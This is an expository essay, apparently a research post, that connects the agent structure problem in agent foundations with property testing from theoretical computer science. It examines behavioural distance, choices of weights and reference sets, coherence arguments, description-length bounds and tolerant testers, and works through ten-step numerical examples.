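# Measuring how far a system is from agent-structured with property testing

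## What agent structure is and what property testing does

The agent structure problem is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also work like one on the inside. It belongs to agent foundations, a small research field that seeks a mathematical account of what agents are, and it has no agreed formal statement yet. Property testing, a well-established branch of theoretical computer science, is the study of algorithms that read a few randomly chosen places of a huge object and then decide whether the object has some property or is far from everything that has it. Nobody appears to have published work that combines the two subjects. They may be worth combining because researchers studying agent structure often need the phrase "nearly an agent" but have no definition for it, and property testing is mostly a theory of what "nearly" can mean and how little of an object an algorithm must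 read to check it.

A *policy* is any system viewed as a rule that maps histories to actions, where a *history* is the sequence of observations (and, where relevant, actions) up to the moment of choice. Thermostats, chess programs and people are all policies, whether or not they are agents. A policy is *agent-structured* if it internally uses a world model, a planning process and a representation of goals. The world model approximates how the environment's next state depends on its present state and the action. The planning process generates candidate actions and uses the world model to predict where they lead, and the representation of goals ranks the predicted outcomes. A chess program that looks ahead through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches has roughly this structure. A *look-up table* for chess, which stores one move for every possible game so far, does not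 have this structure because it retrieves moves without computing them, although the two programs could play exactly the same moves.

### From Garrabrant's question to Wentworth's

On 23 August 2019, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked on the online forum LessWrong whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The question is the earliest entry on the forum's *Agent-Structure Problem* page, which collects discussion of the topic. Garrabrant noted that the question was not well specified, since neither term had a definition, and mostly expected the answer to be no. The aim was to find definitions that would make the answer yes. Defining agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent could produce would do this, but the resulting theorem would be trivial. The hard part is to find a class of architectures that can be identified in two independent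 ways, by what its members do and by how they are written.

John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) put the question in a wider setting. A *selection theorem* shows that systems selected for some kind of performance must have some kind of structure. Natural selection, the training of a machine-learning model and competition for profit all count as selection, but the theorem need not mention any of them and may only describe what the best-performing systems have in common. Wentworth's standard example is the coherence theorems, which show that any strategy not dominated by another is equivalent to maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. These theorems establish that the strategy acts as if it had a utility function and beliefs, but they don't show that anything inside the system corresponds to either. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) goes further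 for one component, proving that a policy with low average regret on suitable prediction tasks must contain a world model. *Regret* is the shortfall of a policy's performance from the best achievable.

*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) sets out Wentworth's version of the full problem. It explains what would qualify for the $5,000 that Thomas Kwa had offered for a precise statement and proof of a theorem Wentworth wanted. The theorem would assume that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small region of their possible states. It would conclude that the system contains a world model and a search process with high probability, approaching 1 as the system grows or the optimisation pressure rises.

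Wentworth uses "search process" to mean any subsystem that takes in a problem, from a fairly broad range of problems, and returns a plan that solves it. It need not list every action and evaluate each one. The definition is a claim about structure because it also requires that everything passing between the subsystem and the rest of the system be either a problem going in or a plan coming out. The world model is also a subsystem with an interface. It takes in observations, and the search process can query it, though Wentworth leaves wide open what those queries look like. Small leaks are allowed. For example, a cosmic ray may flip a bit in the world model, provided it carries no information across the boundary.

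Proofs of behavioural equivalence get "no credit" under these rules, so the coherence theorems don't count. Wentworth also sets a higher bar for disproof than for proof. A proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to work against all such frameworks. The claim is easy to refute for arbitrary programs in arbitrary environments, but Wentworth thinks such a refutation has little relevance to real systems, which are not arbitrary.

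A commenter on Wentworth's post raised a difficulty for any measure of structure by comparing two systems. The first is an agent that fits a world model to its data and then searches for a plan, doing both by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments in the direction that improves a score). The second stores only a plan. At each step it samples some candidate world models, scores each by how well it accounts for the data, and adjusts the plan a little for each candidate in proportion to its score. The commenter argued that the second system converges to the same plan as the first but uses more computation, and that its memory never holds its overall picture of the world. By Wentworth's definition, the second system seems to lack agent structure, because its modelling and planning aren't cleanly separated. On a looser reading, it clearly uses models to plan. The commenter thought it would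 be very interesting to show that the most computationally efficient version must keep modelling and planning separate.

People care about the answer mainly because of what it would let us infer about AI systems. Dovetail, a research group working on the question, starts its page *Agent structure problem* from the view that agents are much more dangerous than other kinds of AI system. If the conjecture is mostly true, we could bound how agentic a system is from its external behaviour alone, which training already measures through the loss. If it is false, some systems perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and it would be worth knowing how to build them. Dovetail's companion page *Behavior versus structure* explains why internals matter. Agent-like structure implies that agent-like behaviour on some inputs will carry over to others, which the behaviour alone does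 not imply.

### Altair's formalism

In early 2024 Alex Altair led a team of six at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, that tried to state the question mathematically. The team did not produce a theorem. Altair says it did not have a conjecture either, because a conjecture must be true or false and several of the terms were still undefined. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) lists the objects such a theorem would mention and describes how they fit together.

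In this setting, a policy and an environment take turns. The environment emits an observation, the policy updates its internal state and emits an action, and the environment updates its own state and emits the next observation. The policy sees only the observations, but its performance depends on the environment's full state. Altair deliberately leaves out embedded agency, the harder case in which the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

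We also need a class of environments that share one set of possible states, so that results can be compared across them. The class has to be diverse, because if it held only mazes without loops, the rule "keep to the left-hand wall" would always succeed, and nobody would call that rule an agent. The class of policies has to be broad enough to include look-up tables, exact and approximate utility maximisers, and whatever algorithms trained networks implement. Each policy needs a description length as well as a behaviour, so the policies have to be something like programs rather than bare functions.

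One then runs every policy in every environment for T steps and gives each policy a single score for overall performance. The natural score is expected utility, with the environments weighted by some probability, perhaps one that favours those with short descriptions. Altair notes that scoring by expected utility does not presuppose that the highest-scoring policies are utility maximisers. Many other policies might move the environment up the ranking.

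The filter keeps the policies whose performance reaches some threshold and whose description length is at most ℓ. The length limit is meant to exclude look-up tables, which could match any well-performing policy action for action. Such a table needs a row for every observation sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with T.

Either condition can be too strict for any policy to meet both. If ℓ is too small, no policy within that length will perform well, so ℓ must be at least the length of some policy that really is an agent. Only finitely many action sequences are possible in T steps, so a performance threshold that keeps rising will eventually exclude every policy. Altair therefore measures the difference from ideal performance, which amounts to regret.

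The last object is the degree of agent structure. Write A(π) for the degree that a policy π has, with 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a look-up table. Altair would like a theorem that supplies a function b with

A(π) ≥ b(ℓ, T, r)

for every policy π of description length at most ℓ and regret at most r after T steps. In machine-learning terms: given how many parameters a model has, how long it ran and how well it did, the theorem returns the least amount of agent structure it can have. Setting b to zero everywhere makes the statement true and worthless. The hope is that b approaches 1 as T grows, r shrinks and ℓ comes down towards the length of an actual agent. Altair grants that this may fail. There could be a family of policies that reach perfect performance in the limit with no agent structure at all, or the limit might depend on which of the three quantities moves first. Other statements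 would also count as progress, for instance that better-than-average policies have a positive amount of agent structure, or that well-performing policies end up containing a model of their particular environment.

All of this depends on A, which has no definition. The commenter's entangled planner shows why A cannot be left to intuition. The planner performs well in the limit, and its program is short, so a cap on description length does not exclude it, though a cap on running time might. Whether the planner refutes or supports the theorem depends entirely on the value A assigns to it.

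In a presentation of the project at the end of the camp, Altair described a cluster of designs around the ideal agent and said, "We want a distance measure between structures, or something like that." Altair guessed that algorithmic information theory would supply this measure. The theory measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and Altair hoped it would make it possible to say that an algorithm is "epsilon bits away" from another.

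A later post from Dovetail's research fellowship, *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, illustrates what can be proved in this style without such a measure. It takes policies to be finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that read the history and goal symbol by symbol and return the action attached to the state they end in. The environment grows in stages, with new states and goals at each stage. Performance is the sum of success probabilities over all starting states and goals, and robustness is how fast that sum grows. A look-up table has finitely many rows and returns a default action for every other input, so once the environment outgrows the rows, the table's performance grows no faster than that of the constant policy that always takes the default action. Hence a policy more robust than every constant policy is not a look-up table. It must return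 each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs, which a finite automaton can do only by looping, so its diagram contains at least two distinct loops. The result infers internal structure from behaviour, but the post itself describes this structure as a long way from agency. The result also shows only that the loops exist, and doesn't provide a quantity that falls as the policy gets better.

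### Property testing

Property testing grew out of program checking. A program meant to compute a certain function has too many possible inputs for anyone to list all its outputs, but anyone can run it on inputs of their choice. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld worked out, for linear functions, how many runs it takes to learn something about the whole list of outputs. Rubinfeld and Sudan (1996), in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing*, treated polynomials and generalized the underlying idea. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998), in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, credit Rubinfeld and Sudan with the first formulation of property testing, and extended it from algebra to graphs. They also let some places count more than others, according to a probability distribution, and considered testers that receive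 random examples instead of choosing where to look.

In *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, Goldreich (2016) models an object as a function that assigns a value to each of n places. A string of bits is such an object, and so is a graph if the places are pairs of vertices and each value indicates whether an edge joins the pair. The distance between two objects of the same size is the fraction of places at which they differ. A *property* is the set of objects that have it, and the distance from an object to a property is its distance to the nearest member of that set. An object is *ε-far* from the property if this distance exceeds ε, so giving it the property would require changing more than a fraction ε of its places. Otherwise it is ε-close.

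A *tester* for a property is a randomised algorithm that receives n and ε and can query the object's value at any place. It must accept every object that has the property with probability at least 2/3, and reject every object that is ε-far with probability at least 2/3. The figure 2/3 is a convention, since repeating the test and taking the majority answer makes the error probability fall exponentially with the number of repetitions. If an object lacks the property but lies within ε of it, the tester may either accept or reject. (Tolerant testers, which must also accept objects close to having the property, can be harder to build.) The *query complexity* is the number of places the tester queries, as a function of n and ε. Reading the whole object takes n queries and always works, so the aim is to use far fewer, ideally a number that does not depend on n.

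This is possible because the tester doesn't have to decide borderline cases correctly, and mistakes on those cases often do little harm. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of a graph that represents a design, where the good designs are the bipartite graphs (those whose vertices split into two groups with no edge inside either group). Their tester always accepts a good design and very probably rejects one that would need many edges added or removed to repair it. It may accept a bad design, but that design can then probably be repaired with few changes.

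The simplest case shows the whole mechanism. Given a string of n bits, is it all zeros? Answering exactly means reading all n places, because a single 1 could be anywhere. The approximate question is whether the string is all zeros or has ones in at least a fraction ε of its places. Raskhodnikova, in *Property Testing Tutorial*, tests it as follows. Pick 2/ε places independently and uniformly at random, reject if any of them holds a 1, and accept otherwise. An all-zero string always passes. If at least a fraction ε of the places hold ones, each pick misses them with probability at most 1 − ε, so all the picks miss with probability at most

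(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e⁻² ≈ 0.14,

by the inequality 1 − x ≤ e⁻ˣ. That is comfortably below 1/3. The length n has dropped out. For ε = 0.01 the tester reads 200 places, whether the string has a million bits or a trillion.

No tester can use far fewer queries than this. An adversary can divide the string into 1/ε equal blocks, then leave it all zeros half the time and otherwise fill one randomly chosen block with ones. An algorithm that makes fewer than 1/(3ε) queries leaves more than two thirds of the blocks untouched. It has to accept when it sees only zeros, since otherwise it would be wrong about the all-zero string. It therefore misses the filled block more than two times in three and errs with probability above 1/3 overall. (Raskhodnikova gives the argument for the all-ones string, and it works the same way with the digits swapped.) The number of queries needed is therefore within a constant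 factor of 1/ε.

To test whether more than half the bits in an n-bit string are ones, Goldreich's tester samples on the order of 1/ε² bits and compares their average with a threshold slightly below one half. The tester has to be randomized, because a deterministic one would need at least n/2 queries even to distinguish a string with a majority of ones from a string with none. Goldreich also gives a property, membership in a certain linear code, that no tester can test with 0.05n queries, even when ε is as large as 0.1. A sensible definition of distance therefore lets us ask how many queries a property requires, but it doesn't guarantee that the number is small.

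### The two vocabularies side by side

A policy is also a function, from histories to actions. Like the functions that program checking started with, it is usually too large to write out but can be queried one history at a time. Most of Altair's terms therefore have a natural counterpart in property testing. The pairing below is a translation, not a published result.

| Agent structure problem | Property testing |
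|---|---|
| Policy | Object, seen as a function |
| History | Place |
| Presenting a policy with a history and noting its action | Query |
| Weights on environments, and through them on histories | Probability distribution over places |
| Cap on description length | Restriction on which objects the tester may meet |
| Regret | Probability that the tester rejects |
| Reference set: the policies that count as agents | Property: the objects that belong to the set |
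| Degree of agent structure, undefined | Distance to the property |

The pairing of regret with rejection is the least obvious, and the analogy depends mostly on it. By the contrapositive of the second half of the tester's definition, an object that the tester accepts with probability greater than 1/3 must be ε-close to the property. Doing well at a few random places therefore implies being near a certain set. The theorem Altair wants would likewise show that doing well in the environments implies being near agent structure. We can call this an *approximate selection theorem*, meaning a selection theorem that bounds the distance from the structure by the shortfall in performance. Property testing has many theorems of this form for graphs, codes and polynomials, and in each of them the distance was fixed before work on the theorem began.

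That step is missing for agents because "agent-structured" does not name a set of functions from histories to actions. Property testing's default distance compares two functions input by input, so for two policies it counts the histories, suitably weighted, on which they act differently. The planning chess program and the look-up table that plays the same moves are the same function, so the distance between them is zero, even though only the planning program is agent-structured. Telling them apart requires describing policies in a form that shows their internals, such as source code, a circuit or the diagram of an automaton. It also requires defining which descriptions make up the reference set and what counts as a small change to a description.

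Goldreich insists that the distance between objects is always the distance between their representations, and two examples in the lecture notes show how the choice of representation can go wrong. The first is the set of strings with an even number of ones. Flipping one bit of any other string puts it in the set, so every string of length n is within 1/n of having the property, and a tester can accept every string without reading it once ε is at least 1/n. Agent structure would have a similar problem if splicing a small planning module into any large program made it an agent and counted as a small change. Every large program would then be nearly agent-structured, and the theorem would hold trivially. The second example has the opposite problem. It encodes every object with a good error-correcting code, which puts any two different objects far apart, so only objects that have the property are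 close to it. Comparing programs by their compressed files might have much the same effect, because an early change can alter most of the bytes that follow.

A usable distance to agent structure has to avoid both of these failures and assign the entangled planner a number that people can defend. It also needs a unit, since Altair's epsilon counts bits of program, while the ε of property testing is a fraction of places. The first doesn't determine the second, because changing a few bits of a program can change its action on every history or on none.

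## Measuring distance between behaviours

The simplest way to compare two policies is to ignore how they work and look only at what they do. Give each history a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The *behavioural distance* between two policies is the total weight of the histories on which they act differently. As with any property, the distance from a policy π to a reference set G is the distance to the nearest member:

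d(π, G) = min over g in G of Pr[π(h) ≠ g(h)],

where h is a history drawn at random according to the weights. Ron (2008), in *Property Testing*, gives this formula for functions in general. Applying it to policies leaves two things to choose, the weights and the reference set, and a bad choice of either makes the distance worthless.

### Choosing the weights

Most work in property testing uses uniform weights, which count every history equally. When a policy receives binary observations, each further step doubles the number of possible histories, so about half of the weight falls on histories that end at the last step, however long the run is. Most histories may also be very unlikely. For example, a uniformly random sequence of camera images is noise, and what a robot does after ten minutes of noise is of little interest to most people.

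On-policy weights count a history by how often it comes up when the policy runs. You can draw one by running the policy, picking a step at random, and taking the history up to that step. The weights depend on the environment and, if actions influence observations, on the policy as well. A chess program that always opens with the same move never reaches most positions, so its on-policy weights leave out what it would do in them. This is a drawback because one reason to study agent structure is to predict behaviour in situations that have not come up. The distance between two policies can also depend on which policy is run to get the weights.

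Sometimes nobody can specify the weights, but examples are easy to collect, for instance from a deployed system's logs. *Distribution-free testing* covers this case by letting the tester draw histories from an unknown distribution and query the policy on any history it chooses. That distribution determines which policies are ε-far, and the tester must meet the usual two requirements whatever the distribution is. Ron mentions a variant in which the tester must also accept any function at distance zero. For policies, the tester would then have to accept a system that acts like an agent on every history that can come up, even if it doesn't on others.

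A tester can need many more queries when it doesn't know the weights. Under uniform weights, the number of queries needed to test whether a function of n binary inputs is a conjunction, meaning that it outputs 1 exactly when certain inputs have specified values, does not depend on n. Glasner and Servedio proved that a distribution-free tester, which doesn't know the weights, needs at least on the order of (n/log n)^(1/5) queries. For monotonicity (switching an input from 0 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to 0), Halevy and Kushilevitz showed that the number of queries rises from linear in n to exponential.

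Halevy and Kushilevitz also found that testing under an unknown distribution takes few extra queries when the class of functions has a *self-corrector*. A self-corrector takes a function close to some member of the class and computes that member's value at any chosen input by querying the function at other inputs. The tester first checks closeness under uniform weights. It then draws inputs from the unknown distribution and rejects if the function disagrees with its corrected value at any of them. Low-degree polynomials have self-correctors, so testing them takes about as many queries under an unknown distribution as under uniform weights. A self-corrector for agents would have to work out what the nearest agent does after one history from what the policy does after others. It is hard to see why that should be possible unless the agents are very regular.

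### A ten-step example

Suppose a run has ten steps, with a binary observation and a choice of two actions at each step. A deterministic policy's observations determine its past actions, so a history is the string of observations so far, and there are 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible histories. The first action alone determines whether the run succeeds, and the correct choice depends on the first observation. The reference set contains a single agent, g, which always makes the correct first choice.

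Suppose a policy copies g except that it takes the wrong first action when the first observation is 1. It differs from g on one of 2,046 histories, so its distance under uniform weights is 1/2046, or about 0.0005. If the observations are instead fair coin flips and we draw a random step of a run, we draw the first step with probability 1/10, and the observation there is 1 with probability 1/2. The distance is then 0.05, about a hundred times larger. The policy's success rate is half that of g.

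A second policy copies g for nine steps and does the opposite on the tenth. Only the first action affects the outcome, so this policy succeeds every time.

| Policy | Distance, uniform weights | Distance, random step of a run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent g | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong first action after observing 1 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Opposite action at the last step | 0.5005 | 0.1 | 1 |

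The policy that fails half the time is closer to the agent, by both measures of distance, than the one that never fails. A policy that acts more like the agent can therefore have higher regret than one that acts less like it.

On-policy weights limit how much two policies' success rates can differ. Suppose the policies differ on a share δ of the steps in runs of length T. The chance that a run contains any difference is at most Tδ, and the policies behave identically until the first one, so their success rates differ by at most Tδ. The example reaches this bound, since 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Uniform weights give no comparable guarantee.

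The bound shows that a policy close to an agent performs well, but an approximate selection theorem must show the converse, that a policy that performs well is close to an agent. The second policy in the example shows that the converse fails when some actions have no consequences. One remedy is to score policies over many environments, chosen so that a wrong action after any history lowers the score in at least a few of them. This may be the best reason for the diverse class of environments that Altair's formalism requires.

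Another remedy is to change what the distance measures. If V(π) is the expected performance of π, define the *distance in value* between π and g as |V(π) − V(g)|, and again take the minimum over the reference set. The policy with the wrong first action is then at distance 0.5 and the policy with the harmless last action at distance 0. But if the reference set contains an optimal policy, the distance in value from π to the set is by definition at most the regret of π, so the desired theorem is trivially true and tells us nothing about agents. It is somewhat better to compare performance in each environment and average the absolute differences, because this separates policies that have the same overall score but succeed in different environments. However, this distance still measures only performance, and a policy can match an agent's performance in every environment without acting like an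 agent.

### Reference sets that contain everything

The other choice is the reference set. A natural candidate is the set of policies that maximise expected utility for some utility function. If the utility function may depend on the whole history, this set contains every policy, so every policy is at distance zero from it. To see this, take any policy π and let the utility of a complete run be 1 if every action in it is the one π would have taken, and 0 otherwise. Then π always gets utility 1, which is the maximum.

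Rohin Shah used this observation against Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that strong optimisation should remove behaviour that is worse than some easily computed alternative. Yudkowsky had concluded that highly optimised agents will look coherent, that is, act as if they maximise expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, crediting Shah, that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, whose utility function returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does.

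People disagree about how much this shows. Grace thinks coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), a reply on LessWrong, calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Training also usually rewards outcomes, so a system that preferred twitching would score badly and not survive. That is a fair defence of Yudkowsky, but it depends on how systems are trained and scored. Every behaviour still maximises some utility function over histories, so this property can't define a reference set for measuring distance.

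The obvious fix is to restrict the utility function, which Richard Ngo examines in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Suppose someone pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If utility can depend on the world's whole trajectory, this person may just like travelling in circles. The trip looks incoherent if utility depends only on the state of the world at a given moment, because the traveller has paid $150 to end up in the same state.

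Ngo raises two problems with this. First, the restriction excludes goals that seem reasonable, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, because no snapshot of the world contains enough information to show whether that has happened. Second, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, since they are now older and remember the trip. If those differences count, every choice is again between new outcomes, and no series of choices can be incoherent. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which differences matter, and the coherence theorems don't settle that. Ngo later added a note saying he doubted the two definitions but stood by the post's general argument.

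Fixing the reward and asking only that a policy be optimal for it in some environment does not exclude any policy, at least in a simple setting. The environment has n states and m actions, and a table gives the probability of each transition between states under each action. The policy sees the current state and has no memory, so it consists of one fixed action per state, and there are m^n such policies. The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. For this setting, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that each of the m^n policies is the unique optimum in an equal volume of environments.

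The proof swaps the effects of actions. Two policies might, for example, differ only in state 3, where the first goes left and the second goes right. From any environment, we can build another by exchanging what "left" and "right" do in state 3 and changing nothing else. The second policy moves through the new environment exactly as the first moved through the old one, so if the first was optimal before the swap, the second is optimal after it. When the policies differ in several states, we make the exchange in each of them. Doing the swap twice restores the original environment, and the swap preserves volume because it only permutes entries in the table. The environments where the first policy is optimal therefore have the same total volume as those where the second is optimal.

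Ties between policies don't affect this. The difference in performance between two policies is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, and Harwood and colleagues construct an environment in which it isn't zero. Almost every environment therefore has exactly one optimal policy, and each policy is optimal in a fraction 1/m^n of environments. If all environments are equally likely at first, learning which policy is optimal shrinks the possibilities by a factor of m^n, which gives log₂(m^n) = n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 1,048,576 policies, and learning the optimal one gives 20 bits.

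The paper presents this as a measure of how much an optimal policy must reflect its world. It is a nice result for that purpose but a discouraging one for reference sets, because "optimal for this reward in some environment" includes every memoryless policy. Each of these policies is also optimal equally often, so the one that takes action 1 in every state is no rarer an optimum than an intricate one. Writing the policy down as a table also takes n log₂ m bits, so the theorem gives no reason to expect anything inside the system beyond a table. Harwood and colleagues state explicitly that they make no claim about the form an internal model takes.

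The equal shares depend on the prior. The result extends to any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled separately in each state. A prior that gives more weight to orderly worlds, in which "left" does much the same thing everywhere, lacks this symmetry, and under it some policies would be optimal more often than others. The proof covers only fully observed environments and exactly optimal, deterministic policies. Harwood and colleagues list as an open question what happens when a policy comes within δ of the optimum, which is the case an approximate selection theorem must cover.

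A look-up table can copy any agent over a finite set of histories. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah compares two players of noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches for the best move with the minimax algorithm, which assumes the opponent will make the best replies. The other looks up its move in a table. They play identically under the normal rules. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays optimally, but the table loses to almost anyone.

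Shah has enlarged the set of histories over which distance is measured. If the rules are part of what the players observe, the two policies act differently on many histories, so the distance between them is no longer zero. But a bigger table, with rows for both versions of the game, brings it back to zero. Nine squares with three possible contents each allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, so both tables are small for a modern computer. With k independent yes-or-no changes to the rules, though, the table may need up to 2^k times as many rows, while the searching program barely grows. This suggests taking the size of the table or program into account as well as distance.

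### What a size bound buys

*Behavior versus structure* points out that the same function has infinitely many programs. These differ in length and running time, but the function can still have a minimum program size. The statement "some program of at most s bits computes this policy" is true or false of the policy as a function, so it defines a property in the technical sense, and a behavioural tester can try to test for it.

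To make a reference set out of this, we can fix one planning procedure that takes a world model of at most 150 bits and a goal of at most 50 bits (figures invented for the example). Each pair yields the policy that takes the action the planner outputs after each history, so the set contains at most roughly 2^200 policies. Unlike the sets in the previous part, this one excludes almost all policies, even if we also include those within a generous distance of it.

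The ten-step example has 2,046 histories and two actions, so there are 2^2046 policies. Under uniform weights, the number of policies within distance ε of a given one is at most 2^(2046·H(ε)), where

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

is the binary entropy function and ε is at most 1/2. For ε = 0.3 it is about 0.881, which gives at most 2^1803 or so policies around each agent. With 2^200 agents, the policies within 0.3 of at least one of them number at most about 2^2003. As a share of all policies this is

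2^2003 / 2^2046 = 2^−43,

or just over that with less rounding, and in any case below 2^−42. Fewer than one policy in four trillion is that close to an agent. Being within 0.3 of the reference set is therefore informative, although 0.3 sounds like a loose tolerance.

The counting argument works until the reference set reaches about 2^243 members, at which point the bound exceeds 1. Longer runs allow much larger reference sets. With 20 steps there are about 2.1 million histories, and at the same distance the argument works until the agents' descriptions reach nearly 249,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes.

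These figures depend heavily on the uniform weights. Suppose we instead draw a random step of a run, so that each of the ten steps has weight 0.1. Consider the policies that follow a table for four steps and then repeat one default action. There are 30 histories of up to four observations, so there are 2^30 tables, and with two possible defaults there are 2^31 such policies. Every policy agrees with one of the tables on the first four steps. The other six steps have total weight 0.6, and one of the two defaults must match the policy on at least half of that weight. So all 2^2046 policies lie within 0.3 of this small set, which a reference set with 2^200 members could easily include.

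So the weights that track performance make it much easier for a policy to be close to something simple. Being close is informative again if the tolerance is smaller. Even with on-policy weights, a standard tail bound shows that the share of policies within 0.05 of at least one of 2^200 agents is below 2^−500. But the policy that failed half its runs was also at distance 0.05. Over ten steps, the bound Tδ guarantees a success rate within 0.1 of an agent's only if the distance is at most 0.01.

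A size bound also doesn't pick out agents. The policy that always takes action 1 has a very short program, and a planner with a suitable goal will recommend it. The count shows that a policy close to the set is compressible, which very few policies are, but it doesn't show whether the policy is compressible because it plans. The bound doesn't exclude a look-up table that reproduces one of the 2^200 agents, either. Excluding such a table requires capping the size of the system itself, as Altair does, or measuring change inside the system, for instance by edit distance on a network's weights.

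### Testing for short descriptions

How many queries would it take to test for membership in such a set? Fewer than one might guess. Draw m histories at random, query the policy on each, and accept if at least one of the 2^200 agents would have taken the same action every time. A true member always passes. If the policy is ε-far from the set, any one agent matches it on all m histories with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so the chance that some agent does is at most 2^200 · e^(−εm). This falls below 1/3 once

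m ≥ (200 ln 2 + ln 3)/ε,

which is 466 histories for ε = 0.3. The figure doesn't depend on the length of the run, and the tester works for any distribution it can sample from. Ron proves a more general statement: if an algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples and always answers with a member of that class, then a tester exists at nearly the same cost.

However, checking 2^200 candidates one by one is computationally infeasible, and checking even one may take a long time if the planner is slow.

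Theoretical computer scientists have studied the closely related problem of using queries to test whether an unknown function of n inputs has a small description, such as a decision tree or a circuit. The counting method works, but it needs more queries as n grows because more inputs allow more small trees, which must be ruled out. Even finding out which input a function depends on takes about log n queries. *Testing for Concise Representations* (Diakonikolas, Lee and colleagues, 2007) removed the dependence on n.

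The tester relies on the observation that many functions with short descriptions depend only slightly on most of their inputs. One example is an OR of s terms, where each term requires certain inputs to have specified values. A term that mentions more than log₂(s/τ) inputs is true in less than a fraction τ/s of cases. Deleting every such term changes the function in less than a fraction τ of cases and leaves at most s log₂(s/τ) inputs that matter. The tester works in three stages.

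1. It divides the inputs at random into groups and looks for groups that influence the output. To check a group, it holds all other inputs fixed, sets the group's inputs at random twice, and sees whether the output changes. If too many groups matter, it rejects.
2. It builds a set of short examples. For a random input string, it splits each influential group into the inputs set to 0 and the inputs set to 1, and checks which half affects the output. This tells it the value of the relevant input without revealing which input that is.
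3. It searches for a function in the class, over this small number of inputs, that fits all the examples. It accepts if it finds one. This stage uses no queries, but it takes time exponential in s.

Diakonikolas and colleagues call the approach testing by implicit learning, because the tester learns the form of the function without learning which inputs it uses. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it uses about s⁴/ε² queries for decision trees and formulas of size s, and about s⁶/ε² for circuits. Bshouty (2019), in *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations*, reduced these to about s/ε for trees and formulas and s²/ε for circuits under uniform weights, and gave a distribution-free tester for trees that uses about s²/ε. Known lower bounds show that s/ε is close to the best possible for trees under uniform weights. The tree and circuit testers still take exponential time.

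A policy fits this framework fairly well if we fix the length of the history and treat the observations as the inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues also handle functions with more than two values per input and more than two outputs, so the framework can accommodate larger sets of observations and actions. But applying their theorem would still require several things that nobody has established for agents.

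Reordering the inputs must not change the class. Small circuits satisfy this, because rewiring the inputs doesn't make a circuit bigger. A set of planners may not, since a policy that plans sensibly from its latest observation needn't look like a planner once its first and last observations are swapped. Every member must also be close to another member that depends on only a few inputs. This seems not to hold for an agent with a good memory, which might need any past observation depending on what it meets next. One could let s grow with the length of the history, but the number of queries would grow too. The method also assumes uniform weights and free choice of queries, but a tester that can only interact with a running system can't always present the history it wants.

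A test for small circuits can't replace a test for agents, even if every agent in the reference set has a small circuit. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a tester for a class doesn't yield one for its subclasses. For example, a thermostat correctly passes the test for small circuits, but that doesn't show it is an agent.

For a reference set of the planner kind, the simple sampling tester may be the more useful starting point. The number of histories it needs depends on the length of the agents' descriptions, and the extra factor of log n that implicit learning removes is only about 20 for a history of a million bits. However, the tester is guaranteed to accept a system only if it exactly matches an agent in the set. Suppose a trained network acts like one of the 2^200 agents on 99% of histories. The chance that 466 random histories miss every difference is 0.99^466, which is less than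 1%. Unless another agent happens to fit the sample, the tester will almost certainly reject the network, even though most people would call it very nearly an agent.

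## Tolerant testing and graded scores of agency

That rejection doesn't violate the definition of a tester, because the network is neither in the reference set nor ε-far from it. No trained network or animal acts exactly like an ideal planner after every history, so the guarantee of acceptance never applies to them. A tester that rejected every system outside the reference set would satisfy the definition, but it wouldn't help us tell near-agents from everything else.

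*Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation* (Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld, 2004) defines a *tolerant tester* with two thresholds, ε₁ < ε₂. The tester must accept every object within ε₁ of the property and reject every object that is ε₂-far from it, each with probability at least 2/3. It may give either answer for objects in between. Setting ε₁ to zero gives the ordinary tester. The paper also studies *distance approximation*, in which the algorithm estimates the distance itself, with proven limits on the error.

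### From yes-or-no answers to a distance

Repeated tolerant tests can estimate a policy's distance from the reference set. If we know the distance lies between a and b, we set ε₁ a third of the way from a to b and ε₂ two thirds of the way, then run the tester. If it accepts, the distance is probably at most ε₂, and if it rejects, the distance is probably at least ε₁. Either answer removes a third of the interval. If the interval initially runs from 0 to 1, its width after eight rounds is (2/3)⁸, or about 0.04. Running each test about thirty times and taking the majority answer keeps the chance of any error in the eight rounds below 1/3.

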